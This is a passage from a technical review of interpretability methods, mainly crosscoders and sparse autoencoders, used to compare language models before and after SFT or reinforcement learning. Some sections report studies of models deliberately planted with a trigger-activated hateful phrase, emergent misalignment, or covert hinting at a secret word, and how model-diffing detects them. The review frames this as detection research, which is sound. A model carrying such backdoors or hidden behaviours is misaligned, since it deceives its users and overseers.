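These circuits are so large that they would overlap considerably by chance. A random 46.0% of the heads would include about 46% of the base circuit, so the SFT figure is only 6 points above chance, while the reinforcement learning figure is about 17 points above. The difference between the two models remains after this correction. But repeated searches on the same model might also find somewhat different heads, so the comparison also needs a baseline for that variation.

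The researchers report that the reinforcement learning model forgot less than the SFT model, even though its outputs had moved further from the base model's by KL divergence. If this holds up, keeping a model's outputs close to the base model's isn't the only way to protect its abilities. The example of models A and B shows how a model could move further and still forget less, because KL divergence also counts changes that make right answers more likely.

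The experiment by Rojas Nunez and colleagues doesn't cleanly refute the rule proposed by Shenfeld and colleagues. That rule uses KL divergence on the new task, whereas Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the earlier tasks, and they report neither the KL values nor the retention scores. The circuits are also for chemistry, the subject of the new training, so the experiment doesn't show that circuits for the earlier tasks survived. The reinforcement learning run started from the SFT model, so the experiment compares SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. On that reading, reinforcement learning restored heads that SFT had removed from the circuit, rather than leaving the circuit unchanged.

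### Learning rates and teachers

Huan and colleagues varied the learning rate as well as the algorithm in their comparison. They used 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning, and this fiftyfold difference could by itself produce larger shifts and more forgetting with SFT.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, show how much SFT settings can affect forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. One SFT run, with a lower learning rate and smaller batches than another, scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on a set of earlier abilities. In another experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B, an SFT run with well-chosen settings matched GRPO on the new task with almost no forgetting. The size of the weight changes didn't distinguish the runs that forgot badly from those that didn't.

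Better settings didn't always close the gap. On questions from the American bar exam, tuned SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on earlier abilities. A tuned on-policy method, in which a copy of the model that had seen the solution guided the model's own answers, gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried many settings for both SFT and reinforcement learning and still found that SFT forgot more, so the learning rate probably explains only some of the difference.

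Joshi and colleagues found that most of the forgetting appeared in tests that require written answers, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. This supports the suspicion that some "forgotten" abilities are intact but harder to elicit.

Another difference is that only Huan and colleagues' SFT models learned from a teacher's solutions. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* theorizes that SFT keeps only the strategies the teacher demonstrates, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems. The paper trained its two SFT students, Gemma and Qwen, with a Qwen teacher and found much broader forgetting in Gemma, which resembles the teacher less. When Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, the new model learned and forgot about as much as its teacher had. A large activation shift after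 SFT may therefore reflect an unfamiliar teacher more than SFT itself.

### Which layers, and which questions?

The measured shift also depends on which layers researchers examine. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked individual features during training and found a maximum drift of 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, and 0.060 at layer 27. A study of layer 6 alone would have reported about a fifth of the change found at layer 27, near the output. Averaging over all layers, as Huan and colleagues did, avoids choosing one arbitrarily, but it can dilute a change confined to a few layers or let layers with large activations dominate the result.

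The choice of questions matters even more in their data. The same reinforcement learning model shifted by 3.5 on other reasoning tasks and by 36.9 on non-reasoning tasks, so a different mix of questions could make its overall shift several times larger or smaller. The choice of tokens also matters. If researchers record activations while each model writes its own answer, some of the difference will come from the different words in the answers. Recording at the end of the question removes that difference but misses any changes from training that appear only during the reasoning.

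*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) takes the second approach, measuring movement along directions associated with particular concepts, such as stereotyping, instead of total movement. SFT compressed some of these directions, while RLVR largely preserved them. For all seven pairs of concept and behaviour examined, the shift along the direction correlated with the change in behaviour. This doesn't prove that the shift caused the change, and the behaviours concern alignment, not reasoning skill. But unlike total distance, movement along a meaningful direction can distinguish a helpful shift from a harmful one of the same length. To apply this to reasoning, researchers would first have to find the directions that correspond to reasoning skills.

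## How do crosscoders compare a model before and after training?

A shift in activations is easier to interpret if researchers know which concept each direction stands for. Researchers can choose directions by hand only for concepts they have already thought of. A crosscoder instead learns a long list of directions from the activations of two models, along with how strongly each direction appears in each model. Researchers can then look for directions that appear mainly after training.

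### Sparse autoencoders

The crosscoder builds on the sparse autoencoder, which analyses a single model. An individual entry in a model's activation vector rarely has a clear meaning. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model represents more concepts than the vector has entries by using overlapping directions, one for each concept. This works as long as few concepts are active at once.

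A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these concepts again. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary:

f_i = max(0, e_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_n d_n

Here x is the activation vector for one token, and x̂ is its reconstruction. Each feature i has an encoder vector e_i, which detects the feature, and a decoder vector d_i, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The dot product e_i · x multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The feature's activation, f_i, is that sum plus the offset b_i, or zero if the total is negative. The vector c is the same for every token. If only features 12 and 507 are active, with activations of 3 and 0.5, the reconstruction is c + 3d_12 + 0.5d_507.

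Training adjusts these vectors and offsets to minimise a loss, averaged over many tokens:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f_1|d_1| + f_2|d_2| + … + f_n|d_n|)

The vertical bars mean length. The squared term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, the rest penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder vector stops the autoencoder from lowering the penalty on active features by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

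Researchers work out what a feature stands for after training the crosscoder, mainly by reading the texts on which the feature is most active. They have to do this because nothing in the loss refers to concepts.

### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended this method to several layers or several models at once. To compare a base model (B) with a trained one (T), researchers run both on the same text and record their activations at the same layer, h^B and h^T. The superscripts are labels, not powers. The crosscoder computes one activation per feature from both models:

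f_i = max(0, e_i^B · h^B + e_i^T · h^T + b_i)

It then uses those activations to reconstruct each model separately:

ĥ^B = c^B + f_1 d_1^B + … + f_n d_n^B

ĥ^T = c^T + f_1 d_1^T + … + f_n d_n^T

Each feature therefore has a single activation on a given token but two decoder vectors. The loss adds up the errors for both models and penalises the combined length of the two decoder vectors:

loss = |h^B − ĥ^B|² + |h^T − ĥ^T|² + λ × sum over features of f_i(|d_i^B| + |d_i^T|)

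If a feature helps to reconstruct only the trained model, its decoder vector for the base model adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks it towards zero. Researchers use this to classify features by their relative decoder norm ("norm" is another word for length):

relative decoder norm = |d_i^T| / (|d_i^B| + |d_i^T|)

A score near 0.5 means the two models share the feature, a score near 1 means it is specific to the trained model, and a score near 0 means it is specific to the base model. For example, if the lengths are 0.2 in the base model and 0.8 in the trained model, the score is 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.8, so the feature is mostly specific to the trained model.

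Published scores are not always comparable. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between the lengths by the larger length and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. This formula gives 0.875 for the same feature, just short of the 0.9 the paper requires to call a feature specific to the trained model.

The score measures where a feature is represented, not whether it improves answers. A crosscoder is trained to reconstruct activations, without labels for whether answers were correct. A feature with a score of 1 could detect errors in a proof or mark where the final answer goes in a box. To find out what it does, researchers have to remove it or force it on (steering) and see how the model's behaviour changes.

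### The first comparison

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative decoder norms fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 features specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. This seemed to show that fine-tuning had added a small set of new concepts and removed some old ones.

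The researchers presented the work as preliminary, and most of the model-specific features had no obvious meaning. In almost all of the shared features, the two decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, but in a few thousand they were barely aligned or partly opposed. The researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model was using the concepts behind these few thousand features in a new way. A search limited to model-specific features would miss such a change.

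### Why shared features can look new

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model. In "complete shrinkage", the penalty removes a feature from the model in which it is weaker. Suppose a feature always has an activation of 1, overlaps with no other feature, and has true lengths of 0.2 in the base model and 0.8 in the trained one. If λ is 0.5 and the crosscoder learns a length of d for the base model, that part of the loss is:

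(0.2 − d)² + 0.5d

This is smallest when d is zero, so the crosscoder represents the feature as absent from the base model. The same calculation for the trained model gives a length of 0.55. The relative decoder norm therefore rises from 0.8 to 1, which makes the feature look entirely new even though the base model already had it.

In "latent decoupling", the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two, one for each model. A shared feature with an activation of 1 and a length of 0.8 in both models has a penalty of 1.6λ. Two separate features have penalties of 0.8λ each, which also add up to 1.6λ. The reconstructions are identical too, so both versions have the same loss.

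To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues used a test they call latent scaling. For each feature that seemed specific to the trained model, they calculated how much of it best fitted the base model's activations and divided this by the amount that best fitted the trained model's activations. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the trained model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

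They also tried BatchTopK, which keeps features sparse by replacing the penalty with a limit on how many can be active. For a batch of tokens, it keeps the largest activations, weighted by decoder length, up to an average of *k* per token, and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a weak decoder vector to zero, and splitting a shared feature uses two of the allowed activations instead of one.

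The table shows how many features each type of crosscoder labelled as specific to the trained model, and how many of those labels were false, meaning that the latent scaling ratio was above 0.6:

| Trained model | With the penalty: labelled | False | With BatchTopK: labelled | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat training | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat training | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
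| Llama 3.2 1B, chat training | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reinforcement learning for reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

In every pair, about half or more of the features that the original method labelled as new were already in the starting model. BatchTopK labelled far fewer features as new, but more of its top-ranked features for the Gemma chat model passed a strict version of the scaling test. Of the top 3,176, 301 passed with BatchTopK, compared with 13 with the original method's penalty.

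Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affected behaviour. They added selected features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured how far the output was from the chat model's own. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the half of the top-ranked features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of an answer, while adding the other half closed only 6%. For the crosscoder trained with the original penalty, ranking features by relative norm did not identify the ones that affected the output.

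Even the better crosscoder failed to reconstruct part of the chat model's activations, and over full responses that part carried at least as much information about behaviour as the part it captured. This matters for reasoning models because their gains may depend on what happens thousands of tokens into an answer. Also, 40% of the new features were active mainly on the chat format's special tokens, which separate the user's messages from the model's.

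### Making room for differences

A crosscoder has a limited number of features, and sharing a feature between both models is usually a better use of it than reserving it for one. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared feature has twice the penalty of a model-specific one but reduces the error in both models. When features are scarce, a model-specific feature has to account for more of the activations to be worth including. In their comparisons, model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

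They reproduced the effect with artificial data. When the crosscoder could learn 4,096 features and the data contained only 450, model-specific features were no more active than shared ones. When it could learn 1,024 and the data contained 700, model-specific features were much more active. Although 1,024 is still more than 700, capacity was apparently limited enough for the features to compete for it.

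To address this, they set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features as shared, gave each one the same decoder vector for both models, and reduced its penalty. These "designated shared features" absorb much of what the models have in common. They then examined a model that other researchers had trained to repeat a hateful phrase when its prompt contained a certain tag. Most of the model-specific features now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour.

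*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. A feature reserved for A cannot help to reconstruct B, so training can't turn it into a shared one. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them specific to one model, this design found more of the 102 than earlier crosscoders did, but it usually also produced more false positives.

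The division also gives every feature reserved for A a relative decoder norm of exactly 1 in A's favour, because the design sets the feature's decoder vector for B to zero. The score therefore can't show whether B lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken had to check that separately, by translating each feature's direction into the other model's activations and testing whether steering had the same effect there.

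### Delta-Crosscoder and its test

These methods still learn mainly by reconstructing whole activation vectors, so a small change contributes little to the loss even if it has a large effect on behaviour. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term for the difference between the two models:

delta loss = |(h^T − h^B) − sum over non-shared features of f_i(d_i^T − d_i^B)|²

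The crosscoder has to predict this difference from its non-shared features alone, which make up 80% of the dictionary. Kassem and colleagues also changed the crosscoder's training text so that the effects of fine-tuning are visible in more of it. They had the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, then ran both models on all the answers.

Researchers tested the method on ten models, each deliberately fine-tuned to have a known behaviour. Six showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful advice makes a model harmful more generally. Two had learned false facts, one had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and one had learned to like cats from training on lists of numbers.

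For each model, the researchers examined the three non-shared features with the highest relative decoder norms. They counted a success if steering with one of them changed the planted behaviour and the texts that activated it most strongly fitted that behaviour. The successes were:

| Planted behaviour | Models | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, k = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
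| Emergent misalignment in Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Emergent misalignment in Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Secret word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Liking for cats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

With *k* set to 200, BatchTopK succeeded on four or five models (the paper gives both numbers). Ten successes out of ten is a clear improvement on six, but six of the ten models are variations on one behaviour in two model families, so they are not ten independent tests. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, which makes the right feature easier to recognise. In a separate comparison, an AI grader that wasn't told the purpose of the fine-tuning had to infer it from the features. The results were about as good as those of the Activation Difference Lens, a method that doesn't use a learned dictionary, except on the liking for cats, where that method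 did better.

Because Delta-Crosscoder is built to find differences, it might report some that don't exist. When the researchers compared two identical copies of a Llama model, every non-shared feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method reported no false differences. But this is an easy test, because identical copies have identical activations on the same text. A harder test would compare two models that differ only in ways unrelated to the behaviour of interest, such as their random training seed.

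### What this means for reasoning training

None of the ten models had been trained to reason, and planted behaviours are easier to treat as new features than a gain in reasoning would be. Reasoning training may instead change how strongly, or where, a model uses concepts it already had. A search for new features could miss or misread some of these changes.

Suppose the base model has a feature for rechecking a calculation, and training makes the feature twice as strong wherever it occurs. Its relative decoder norm would be 2 / (1 + 2), or about 0.67. To pass the cut-off of 0.95 that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use, the feature would have to be 19 times as strong in the trained model. A researcher who examined only the highest-scoring features would miss it, even if doubling its strength had produced most of the gain.

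Training could also make the model recheck in places where the base model did not. A crosscoder has one activation per feature for both models, so a shared feature can't be on in one model and off in the other. The crosscoder would need a separate feature for the new places, and that feature would look specific to the trained model even though the concept is old. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this case from a new concept. In their original Gemma crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of features that pointed in almost the same direction, where each pair had one feature specific to each model. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts.

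A feature might also stay the same while later layers respond to it differently. A crosscoder trained on the feature's own layer would then show no change. A count of new features can therefore underestimate or overestimate how much reasoning training changed the model.

The last row of the table from Minder and colleagues, in which BatchTopK found no new features after reinforcement learning for reasoning, is hard to interpret. The result fits the idea that this training mostly adjusts existing features. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) similarly found that reinforcement learning mainly preserved and reweighted shared features, while SFT added many new ones. But BatchTopK is also biased towards shared features. In Minder and colleagues' example, a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is selected over a feature that lowers it by 1.0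 in only one model. The starting model had also already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so any features it needed for reasoning may have formed before the reinforcement learning.

Some more direct evidence suggests that abilities gained through reinforcement learning are partly in shared features. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) studied a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to call software tools. They used a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves some features for the trained model. Steering one reserved feature increased the share of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points, while steering 38 shared features increased it by 62.5 points. The test used only 40 prompts, so the two results are effectively tied. The reserved features offer a more compact way to control the behaviour,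 but the results don't show that the ability is confined to them.

When Kassem and colleagues steered base models by adding the emergent misalignment directions, those models also gave harmful answers. The base models could evidently already respond to these directions, even though Delta-Crosscoder had ranked them among the features most specific to the fine-tuned models. If the same holds for reasoning, a high relative decoder norm may identify an ability that the base model already had and that training made easier to trigger.

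An alternative to crosscoders is to track how the base model's features change. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the base model, then continue training it on the fine-tuned model and observe which features change. Lindsey and colleagues describe a simpler version, which applies the base model's autoencoder unchanged to both models and compares which features are active on the same prompt. They suspect that crosscoders work better when fine-tuning uses more computing power relative to pretraining. For a short reinforcement learning run, tracking old features may therefore be more informative than searching for new ones, though an autoencoder trained only on the base model could miss a new concept.

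## Have crosscoders found features that carry a gain across domains?

A feature that appears mainly after training can explain a general gain only if reinforcement learning strengthened it and it improves answers in several domains. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Dan Shi and colleagues report that 50 features in one model and 16 in another control whether a gain from mathematics training spreads to other subjects. This is the most direct attempt so far to trace a general gain to particular features.

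### Three models in one dictionary

Shi and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, on the 47,000 mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues had assembled. Like Huan and colleagues, they trained one copy of each model with GRPO and another with SFT on solutions from a larger Qwen model.

A crosscoder for two models can't show whether a feature that looks new after reinforcement learning also appears after SFT, because each crosscoder learns its own dictionary. The team therefore trained a single crosscoder on the middle layers of all three models (base, SFT and reinforcement learning). Its training text had 400 million tokens, half from a dataset of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and half from general sources. Each feature has one decoder vector per model, and its score for the reinforcement learning model is:

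attribution to RL = |d^RL| / (|d^base| + |d^SFT| + |d^RL|)

The bars mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, or its size. A feature whose vectors are the same size in all three models scores one-third for each. If the sizes are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, with the largest in the reinforcement learning model, the feature scores 0.6 for that model.

The models shared most features, but the SFT model had many that scored highly for it alone, while the reinforcement learning model had few. Crosscoders that compared the models in pairs showed the same pattern, including in a third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Shi and colleagues conclude that SFT builds many specialised features and discards old ones, while reinforcement learning mostly adjusts the strength of features the base model already had.

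The contrast is plausible, but the design probably exaggerates it. The learning rate for SFT was 50 times the rate for reinforcement learning, as it was for Huan and colleagues. The crosscoders also used the original sparsity penalty, which can make a shared feature look specific to the model in which it is stronger. A later paper, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), trained its three-model crosscoders with BatchTopK, which largely avoids this error. It also checked that one crosscoder explained nearly the same share of the variance (75.5% to 76.0%) in four versions of the student model. Without this check, a model that the crosscoder reconstructs badly might seem to have lost features.

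Shi and colleagues also trained a separate crosscoder at each of five points in a run and listed the 50 most model-specific features each time. The SFT lists stayed similar from early on, but the reinforcement learning lists had almost nothing in common until near the end, which the team interprets as a sign that reinforcement learning keeps reorganising the model's features. Noise could give the same result, because if few features differ much between the models, the top 50 will include many near-ties that a slightly different crosscoder would order differently. The team also warns that separately trained crosscoders may learn entirely different dictionaries, and doesn't explain how it matched features between them.

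All these comparisons rest on one training run of each kind. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much a second run would differ in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to call functions and repeated each kind of training with different random seeds. They applied the base model's sparse autoencoder to every version and listed each version's 10,000 strongest links, which are pairs of features in layers 14 and 22 that are active together. The distance between two models is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity of their lists (the number of links in both lists divided by the number in either).

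The SFT models differed from the base model by 0.057 to 0.061 and from one another by only 0.034 to 0.038, so SFT changed the model well beyond the variation between runs. The GRPO models differed from the base model by 0.034 to 0.039 and from one another by 0.035 to 0.039. By this measure, GRPO changed the model no more than a change of seed did, although the model had improved at its task. Chen and colleagues describe this as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that nothing changed. Their GRPO runs were short.

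They also prove a limit on what repeated runs can establish. Even if training changed the links no more than a rerun does, the chance that all *k* trained models are further from the base model than from one another can still be as high as 1/(*k* + 1), or 20% for four runs. A single run provides no distance between reruns to compare, so some of the features that Shi and colleagues attribute to reinforcement learning may be specific to the run they studied.

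### How much transfer was there to explain?

Shi and colleagues tested the models on mathematics and on five other benchmarks, all of them multiple-choice. The scores, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | 4B: base | 4B: SFT | 4B: RL | 7B: base | 7B: SFT | 7B: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
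| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
| SciQ (science) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

Outside mathematics, reinforcement learning added an average of 9.9 points to the smaller model and 1.9 to the larger one. Most of the smaller model's gain comes from CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options. Without this benchmark, the smaller model's average gain is 4.7 points. It started at 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, which is what a model would get by choosing the same letter every time. The larger model, which could already do the task, lost 1.5 points. The most likely explanation is that the smaller model learned to use the answer format, not that mathematics problems taught it common sense.

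It is also unclear how much reasoning these benchmarks involve. The team ran them with a standard program, the Language Model Evaluation Harness. By default, it scores these tasks by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, without letting the model write anything first. If the team kept those settings, the models never used the step-by-step writing that the training had rewarded.

### Choosing the "generalization-controlling" features

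To find features behind the transfer, Shi and colleagues collected the questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement learning model got right. They recorded both models' activations at the final token of each question and gave every feature a score for each benchmark:

score = average over these questions of (activation in the RL model − activation in the base model)

For each benchmark, the team kept the features that scored above 20% of the highest score, then took those that appeared on all five lists. This left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one. Some of the lists overlapped by more than 80%, which they see as evidence that the features don't depend on the task.

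The overlap may come from the benchmarks' shared format. All five are multiple-choice, and the activations come from the last token before the answer, so a feature that signals "choose an option now" could appear on every list without making any answer more accurate. The score uses only questions on which the trained model newly succeeded, so it can't separate a feature that helps from one that training made more active on every question. Comparing these questions with ones that both models got wrong would help to exclude the second kind.

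The larger model's results on CommonsenseQA show the difficulty most clearly. Its score fell, so more answers must have changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For example, out of every 1,000 answers, 40 might have become right and 55 wrong. The method would select "generalization" features using only the 40, even though the model did not improve on the benchmark.

### Removing and amplifying the features

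The team then intervened on the selected features. They set them to zero in the reinforcement learning models, and in the base models they fixed each one at an activation of 3.0. They measured the effect only on the questions that the base model had got wrong and the trained model right. They also added two benchmarks that had played no part in the selection, LogiQA (logical reasoning) and PIQA (everyday physics). The table gives the changes in percentage points, along with the score that random guessing would produce:

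| Benchmark | Guessing | Set to zero, 4B | Set to zero, 7B | Amplified, 4B | Amplified, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | 20–25% | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | 25% | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | about 25% | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA (unseen) | 25% | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
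| PIQA (unseen) | 50% | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the features are necessary for the transfer and that strengthening them in the base model reproduces it, even on new tasks. Every number in the table has the sign expected if they are right.

However, the choice of questions guarantees those signs. The team selected questions on which the trained model scored 100% and the base model scored 0%, so any disturbance that changes either score can only lower the trained model's or raise the base model's.

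Amplification could produce gains this large merely by disturbing the base model. If it made the base model's answers completely random, the model would get about 25% of the LogiQA questions and 50% of the PIQA questions right. The reported gains are 23.3 and 24.0 points on LogiQA and 28.2 and 32.9 points on PIQA. These two unseen benchmarks were meant to show that the features work generally, but neither result exceeds what guessing would give. A disturbance could produce the losses just as easily, since randomizing a third of the trained model's answers to four-option questions would lower its score by 25 points.

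Seven of the 14 gains from amplification exceed the guessing rate, and the 55.6-point gain on SciQ is more than double it. These gains deserve some weight, but all seven come from benchmarks that the team had used to choose the features. A disturbance can also do better than guessing if the base model only slightly prefers a wrong answer and ranks the right one second, because dislodging the first choice would then often produce the right answer.

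The paper doesn't report the number of questions behind each percentage, and some of the sets may be tiny. The larger model's SciQ results, 44.4% and 55.6%, match 4 and 5 questions out of 9, though multiples of nine would also fit. With nine questions, each one would change the result by 11 points.

Testing the whole benchmark would reveal damage that is missed by testing only the questions the base model got wrong. Suppose the base model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and amplification makes it guess at random on all of them. Its overall accuracy would fall from 80% to about 25%. But on the 20 questions it had previously got wrong, its accuracy would rise from zero to about 25%, which this method would record as a gain.

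### The missing control

The paper's most important omission is a test that zeroes or amplifies an equal number of other, randomly chosen features with similar activations.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) gives an example of such a test. It pairs each single-token feature with five random features of similar activation strength and removes them at the same places in the text. Removing the random features had almost no effect on the model's outputs, while removing the single-token features did measurable damage. Shi and colleagues' features might also pass this test, but removing random features could do more damage in their setup, because they removed up to 50 features at once, on questions where the two models already disagreed and a small disturbance might change the answer.

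One random set may not be enough as a comparison. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), removing a chosen group of attention heads from a small model lowered its score on one task by 38 points. Removing a random group of the same size from the same layers lowered it by 21 points on average across ten draws, with results ranging from a 73-point loss to a 1-point gain. With only one random group, the chosen heads could have looked essential or irrelevant, depending on the draw.

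In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo used a crosscoder to compare Qwen3-4B with a version trained on mathematics with GRPO and LoRA. The features most specific to the trained model reappeared when they retrained the crosscoder with new seeds. But in a paired test with a sample of 100, removing these features had no detectably greater effect on the task than removing random features of matched strength.

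Fujisawa and Kondo also compared the base model with itself. None of 12 crosscoders found model-specific features when both copies received the same text. When the copies received different halves of the data, the crosscoders found 50 to 200 times as many such features as in the comparison between the base and GRPO models, and these were about as stable across seeds. A difference in the text alone can therefore produce a large and reproducible set of "specific" features.

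This shows that features can look convincing on every measure except a controlled intervention and still have no detectable role in the gain. It doesn't directly refute Shi and colleagues, who chose features by their activity on particular questions, not by how specific they were to the trained model.

Shi and colleagues' comparison of the two training methods supports a weaker claim, that SFT changed the middle layer's features more than reinforcement learning did with these settings. The interventions show that the selected features can affect answers, as many other sets of features might, but not that these features produced the transfer. A stronger test would be to choose features using one set of questions, intervene on them across entire benchmarks that include new questions, and compare the results with those from many random sets of features.

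### Formatting features

A set of features could also raise scores in several domains without improving the model's reasoning in any of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined the features that changed most during training. Those that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, symbols that mark the start and end of a formula, and breaks between paragraphs or reasoning steps. Those that weakened responded to the things a problem describes, units of measurement, and connecting text. The features that followed the reward most closely formed a similar list.

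The researchers then added the directions of the strengthened features to layer 27 of the base model. As they increased the strength, the score rose to a peak and then fell. At the peak, the base model matched the fully trained one within the margin of error on strict grading, lenient grading, and how often it put its answer in the required tags. Random directions produced no such peak, so an arbitrary disturbance doesn't explain the result. The researchers conclude that much of the early improvement came from making it easier for the grader to extract answers that the model could already compute.

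This experiment provides better causal evidence than Shi and colleagues do, but for a much less impressive cause. It doesn't show that these features carry a gain to other domains, but they could wherever a benchmark expects the same format.

### A single feature for calling tools

The tool-use study by Shportko and colleagues shows what a narrow gain might look like inside a model. A single feature was behind the 65-point gain in correct tool choices. The researchers had a language model describe the texts that activated this feature most strongly, and found that it responds to the template markers around a tool call and the response after it, not to the general idea of using a tool.

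In one of the paper's examples, the prompt listed seven tools for handling text and lists. Before steering, the model replied that the request was unclear and asked for more details. After steering, it invented a user who wanted to split a list of numbers into pairs, then called the list-splitting tool. The grader counted this as correct because it checked only whether the model had named a tool from the prompt, though asking for details was arguably the better reply.

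Results from the base model also suggest that training taught a format. The researchers replaced the model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction of them, without steering any feature. Across 48 crosscoders, the share of correct tool names rose from zero to an average of 6.8%, but the model never produced the required format. It apparently could choose a suitable tool some of the time but lacked the template for calling it. If so, the gain from training should carry over to tasks that use the same template, but perhaps not to others. The study covers only one task, so it doesn't test this prediction.

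The same procedure raised the trained model's score from 19% to an average of 50.1%, again without amplifying a chosen feature. The crosscoders had learned partly from tool-use text, so reconstruction was not a neutral change. Even so, the 31-point rise from reconstruction alone shows that an intervention can easily improve a score for reasons unrelated to the feature being tested.

The evidence that one feature is enough is also preliminary. The 65-point gain is the best result from many combinations of features and steering strengths, and the researchers didn't repeat it on new prompts. Steering a single feature did produce gains of at least 35 points in seven of the nine layers they tried. Features reserved for the base model had no effect, but they couldn't have had one, because the crosscoder's design prevents them from changing the trained model. The study also didn't test the base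 model with a prompt designed to get the best tool use out of it. Shportko and colleagues therefore describe the feature as changing how readily the model makes tool calls, and don't claim that training created the ability.

### Reasoning features or characteristic words?

Many studies look for reasoning features by comparing text that contains reasoning with text that doesn't. Written reasoning also has its own vocabulary, such as "Wait" and "Let's break this down", so a feature may respond only to the words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this in six open models. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they chose the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, as measured by Cohen's d:

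d = (average activation on reasoning text − average activation on other text) / standard deviation

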